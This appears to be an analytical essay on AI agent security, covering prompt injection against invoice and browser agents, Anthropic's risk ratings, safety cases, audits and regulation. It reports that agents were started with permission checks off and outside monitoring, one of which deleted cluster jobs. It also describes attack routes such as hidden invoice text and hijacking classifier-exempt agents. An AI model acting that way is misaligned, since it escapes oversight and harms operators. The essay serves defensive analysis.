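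In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic commits to keeping its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons as rigorous as they are now, but writes that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". This commits the company to an effort rather than a result. Its own tests suggest this caution is justified. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that an automated attacker had matched or beaten the best human submission in all 24 comparisons against its biological weapons classifiers. The attacker took one or two days, while the human contestants had weeks or months.

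### What gradual release can teach

The best argument for releasing an imperfect agent is that people will use it in ways no tester thought of. Ayush Paul was able to find the hole in Claude's browsing rules, and Johann Rehberger was able to get past auto mode, because both products were available to attack. OpenAI plans to study real attacks across its products and train against the techniques it sees. A developer that starts with a small group of users can learn from failures while they are still few.

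How much it learns depends on how many failures it notices. Suppose 10,000 people use an agent for a month and the developer sees no hijackings. If the developer would notice a share *d* of them, the rule of three becomes

$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{10{,}000 \times d}$$

where *p* is the chance that a given user is hijacked in a month. With perfect detection, the upper limit is 0.03%. If the developer notices only one hijacking in ten, it is 0.3%, which would still allow 30,000 hijackings a month after a release to 10 million people. Attackers may also ignore a product with 10,000 users and start work once it has 10 million.

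The security objection is that developers learn from failures in which users lose money or data. Clinical trials partly answer this objection in medicine, because volunteers agree to take part and doctors watch them closely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) recommends trials of this kind for AI's effects on mental health. By contrast, people who try a new browser agent may know little about the risk, and the people whose emails it reads haven't agreed to take part.

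Anthropic's release of its Mythos models came closer to the medical approach. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) recounts that after tests showed a leap in hacking ability, Anthropic gave selected organisations access so they could secure their software. The public later got Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5 but more classifiers to block dangerous requests. The first users knew why access was limited, and many had security staff. But Anthropic mainly worried that people would misuse the model, so this release isn't a precedent for protecting ordinary users from prompt injection.

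### Risks rated "low" and "very low"

Anthropic (2026) has committed to publishing Risk Reports, which assess the risks from all its deployed models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is 186 pages long and covers the period up to 15 July. It deals with catastrophic harm from misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Hacking has no chapter or rating of its own, although hacking incidents were the main reason one of the ratings changed.

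That rating was for misalignment in high-stakes settings. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had called a similar risk "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the rating was "low".

The August argument has eight main claims. One is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour widely, and unknown to Anthropic, is "very unlikely". Another is that if it did exist, something would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic treats each part of the risk as a product:

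$$\text{risk} = \text{chance of misalignment} \times \text{expected harm} \times \text{share of harm not prevented}$$

Phrases like these are hard to multiply. If "very unlikely" means anything from 1% to 10%, and "somewhat likely" to prevent harm means that 20% to 50% of it still occurs, the product ranges from 0.2% to 5%, a 25-fold difference. These percentages are invented, and exact ones might suggest knowledge that nobody has. The advantage of Anthropic's format is that a critic can challenge each claim separately.

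Anthropic lists eight ways in which a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe and argues that each is unlikely. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that this would be better evidence about unexpected dangers if the eight had been a "held out test set", meaning cases that Anthropic hadn't prepared for. The idea comes from machine learning, but a security engineer would make much the same complaint about a list of known attacks.

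Anthropic thought that its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because recent incidents had made it less certain. This was prudent, but it means the rating didn't follow from the written argument alone. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

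The report discusses prompt injection as a possible route to biological weapons. An attacker might use a hostile page to hijack an agent that is exempt from the usual classifiers and make it work on a weapon. Anthropic calls significant help by this route extremely unlikely, partly because criminals could more easily use the same method to get free computing for ordinary work, and nobody is known to have done so on a large scale. The lack of known cases is better evidence here than for most kinds of attack, because whoever pays for the stolen computing might notice the bill. It is only weak evidence that small thefts of data are rare.

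### Who checks the ratings

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a formal role in the company's governance, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report since April 2026. It hadn't done so for the August report. Anthropic did ask Claude to review part of the draft, with access to internal documents and messages. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Claude took 24 minutes and called the section candid, but found that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair. Claude can find real faults despite its obvious conflict of interest, but that conflict makes its praise weak evidence.

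METR has reviewed the sections on automated research in Anthropic's February and August risk reports. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report didn't adequately support its risk rating of "very low". Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the August report that the risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

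The threshold was whether AI had doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic said publicly that its research was significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version expressed less certainty, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. Given the uncertainty, "about two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

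Anthropic can also change the thresholds. In May it rewrote its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The old version applied to AI that could "significantly help" people make them, and the new one applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The August report acknowledges that Anthropic's models may provide significant help but says they don't meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, but a commitment restrains a company less if it can change the threshold as its models approach it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, welcomes the added transparency of Risk Reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

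### Eleven months without the filters

For a security engineer, the most useful part of the August report may be its account of a mistake. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons didn't run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often poorly. Anthropic now thinks that before April an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

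A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the classifiers and the record of what they would have flagged, so nobody reviewing flagged traffic could have noticed the problem.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the human side of the conversations:

| Transcripts flagged as high risk | Number |
|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From deliberate tests of the safeguards (red-teaming) | 378 |
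| Other | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 |

Staff read all 62 of the other transcripts and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Finding nothing in a sample of 30 is still consistent with problems in nearly one in ten of the red-teaming transcripts. Those transcripts also deserved particular attention. Anthropic says a red-teaming job would have given an attacker a way in, and it would also have given them an excuse for asking dangerous questions.

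In its February Risk Report, Anthropic rated the danger from these weapons "very low" while the gap was still open, because it hadn't considered the feedback platforms. It has since corrected the rating to "low". It also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that similar problems exist.

The traffic never reached a classifier, so a better one wouldn't have helped. This was a failure of what Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation. The same report describes an employee's agent that started other agents with their permission checks turned off and outside the company's monitoring. One of them deleted a large number of jobs from a sensitive computer cluster, which Anthropic discovered because the jobs were missing.

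### Four proposals for an agent that pays invoices

Suppose a 40-person company wants an agent to read its accounts inbox and pay its suppliers. A fraudster sends an invoice in a real supplier's name, with hidden text saying the supplier has changed banks. What should the developer have to show before selling this agent?

A laboratory can justify a release with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for outside audits. The Singapore Consensus comes with ten principles for managing agents. Governments could also require the kind of deterministic controls that Bhattarai and Vu consider essential.

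| Proposal | Evidence required | Who checks it | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case | An argument with evidence for each claim | The developer's reviewers, or a regulator | A regulator may refuse permission; without one, the developer decides |
| AI Assurance Levels | Tests and company records, with deeper access at higher levels | Independent auditors | A critical report, which may affect customers and insurers |
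| Singapore principles | Depends on the principle | Developers, customers and others share responsibility | No set penalty |
| Mandatory deterministic controls | Proof or review showing that code checks every risky action | A regulator or independent engineers | The code blocks the action; a product without the control can't be sold |

The last row describes how a mandate could work, since Bhattarai and Vu propose an architecture and not a law.

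### The safety case and its critics

Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil installations since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. An operator cannot start work until the regulator accepts its case. For AI, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) divides the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that a system cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the system behaves well even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe.

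The invoice agent's case would mostly use the second kind. Its main claim might be that no email from outside can cost the company more than $10,000 before someone notices. Three further claims would support it:

1. The agent can pay only bank accounts on a list that it can't edit.
2. The payment software stops all payments once they reach $10,000 in a day.
3. An employee compares each day's payments with the company's orders and notices any that are wrong.

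Engineers can check the first two by reading the code and trying to bypass it. The third is much weaker. If the employee had a 13.6% chance of spotting a continuing fraud each day, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, the fraud would last about seven days on average and could cost about $74,000. The developer would have to test real employees or lower the daily limit.

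Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made the standard criticism of safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, which psychologists call confirmation bias. For example, the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, had a safety case, but one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Leveson recommends that analysts look for ways a system could be dangerous instead.

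Defenders reply that a safety case can include that search. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby ask the writers of a safety case to record and address reasons a claim might be false, called defeaters. For the invoice agent, one defeater is that a fraudster could persuade an employee to add a false account to the list. Another is that a dishonest supplier already on the list could send hidden text telling the agent to copy confidential emails into the payment reference. The second would defeat any claim that the agent is safe to use with private data, even if the company lost no money.

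The reply works only if someone who wants to find faults reviews the argument. Leaving the argument unwritten wouldn't remove the bias, and it would give critics less to examine. Because Anthropic had written down its February argument, METR was able to show that it was inadequate. But the company still decides whether to release a model.

### What an auditor would look at

The AI Assurance Levels concern who examines AI systems and the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and examine the organisation as a whole. AAL-4 would let them rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, so Brundage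 and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced companies.

As with Common Criteria, a higher level means more evidence, but an AAL-2 audit would also examine how the company makes decisions. In 2025 an auditor could have tested the classifiers in Anthropic's public products, found them working, and still missed the eleven-month gap, because finding it required checking which other routes led to the models. An AAL-2 audit would have had a better chance of finding it, though Anthropic's own staff, with more access than any auditor, missed it for most of a year.

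An AAL-1 audit of the invoice agent might test it with hostile emails but accept the company's description of how the supplier list works. At AAL-2, the auditor would also inspect the actual settings, interview the people who can change the list, and check whether any test account can bypass the payment limit. The finding should expire when its assumptions change. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so a new model or a new bank connection would require another check.

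Outside checks in late 2026 were near the first two levels. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) had access through the API that developers use and some information from Anthropic, which could edit METR's summary before it went into the system card. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access like an employee's. Both arrangements were voluntary. Several contributors to the AAL proposal work for METR and other organisations that assess AI companies, so they might benefit from more auditing. Brundage and colleagues want payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

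### Ten principles and one hard limit

The Singapore principles, which followed a meeting of scientists, companies and governments in May 2026, are broader than the other proposals. The right-hand column shows how a developer might apply each principle to the invoice agent.

| Principle | What the developer might have to show |
|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent can read one inbox and pay listed suppliers, and do nothing else |
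| Traceable identity | The bank's records distinguish its payments from an employee's |
| Auditability | A log links each payment to the email that led to it |
| Validated deployment | It worked in a trial at a real company with small payments |
| Adversarial resilience | Attackers who knew its defences failed to redirect money |
| Multi-agent stability | A supplier's billing agent can't talk it into paying twice |
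| Runtime assurance | Software checks each payment before it leaves |
| Interruptibility | An employee can stop the agent and cancel waiting payments |
| Legibility | An employee can understand why it paid |
| Human oversight | A named person decides on unusual payments |

Some of these principles are easy to check, and least privilege has been standard advice since 1975. Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that the evidence behind the principles varies, and that work on multi-agent systems is still at the research stage. "Adversarial resilience" also sets no minimum for how many attackers must fail, or for how long, so a developer with 129 clean test scenarios could claim to satisfy it and a security engineer could disagree.

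Responsibility is also hard to assign, because the agent's developer, the company that uses it, the cloud provider and the makers of any free software inside it may each control part of the risk. If the company gives the agent access to a second bank account, the developer's evidence may no longer apply. Casper and Mindermann argue that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability, since existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents.

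A mandatory deterministic control would be a narrower but much stricter requirement. Before release, the developer would have to show that the agent can reach the bank only through code that checks the account and the amount. A 99% success rate at refusing false accounts wouldn't count towards this requirement.

The rule would not catch an inflated invoice from a supplier on the list unless the code also compared the invoice with an order. The rule also suits the invoice agent far better than it suits Atlas. A regulator can say what the code must check for an invoice agent because that agent has one risky action, but nobody can list in advance everything that people will ask a browser agent to do.

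### What governments required in December 2026

In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

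Outsiders cannot easily tell what evidence would satisfy the government. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. According to Anthropic, companies have signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Newton (2026) points out in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* that OpenAI was not obliged to publish its detailed account of the attack.

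The European Union has binding rules, but they don't fit the invoice agent well. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. The Act doesn't set a pass mark for the testing.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act bears more directly on the dispute between the two fields. It requires "high-risk" AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and to resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour. Developers must also state how accurate the system is. The article therefore requires both a machine learning measurement and a security property, but technical standards and judgement determine what level of each is "appropriate". The Act's high-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but an agent that pays a company's bills probably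 isn't among them. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these requirements, to as late as December 2027 for many systems.

From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require many products with digital components to reach the market without "known exploitable vulnerabilities". If prompt injection as a whole counts as one, a developer who admits that it can't be fully solved might be unable to sell a browser agent in Europe. If only specific flaws count, the developer would have to fix the flaws it knows about but could sell the agent while others remain undiscovered. The second reading seems more likely, because the first would ban most agents that read untrusted text.

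Europe already has something close to a deterministic control for payments. EU rules in force since 2019 generally require a bank to authenticate the customer for an electronic payment, using two independent factors such as a password and a phone. For online payments, the approval must be tied to the exact amount and recipient. If hidden text made the invoice agent substitute a fraudster's account after an employee had approved a payment, the approval would no longer be valid. However, the fraudster could still put the false account into the request before the employee sees it, and hope the employee approves it without checking. The rules also let a bank skip authentication for recipients on a list that the customer has approved, so the invoice agent's safety would again depend on who can change the list.
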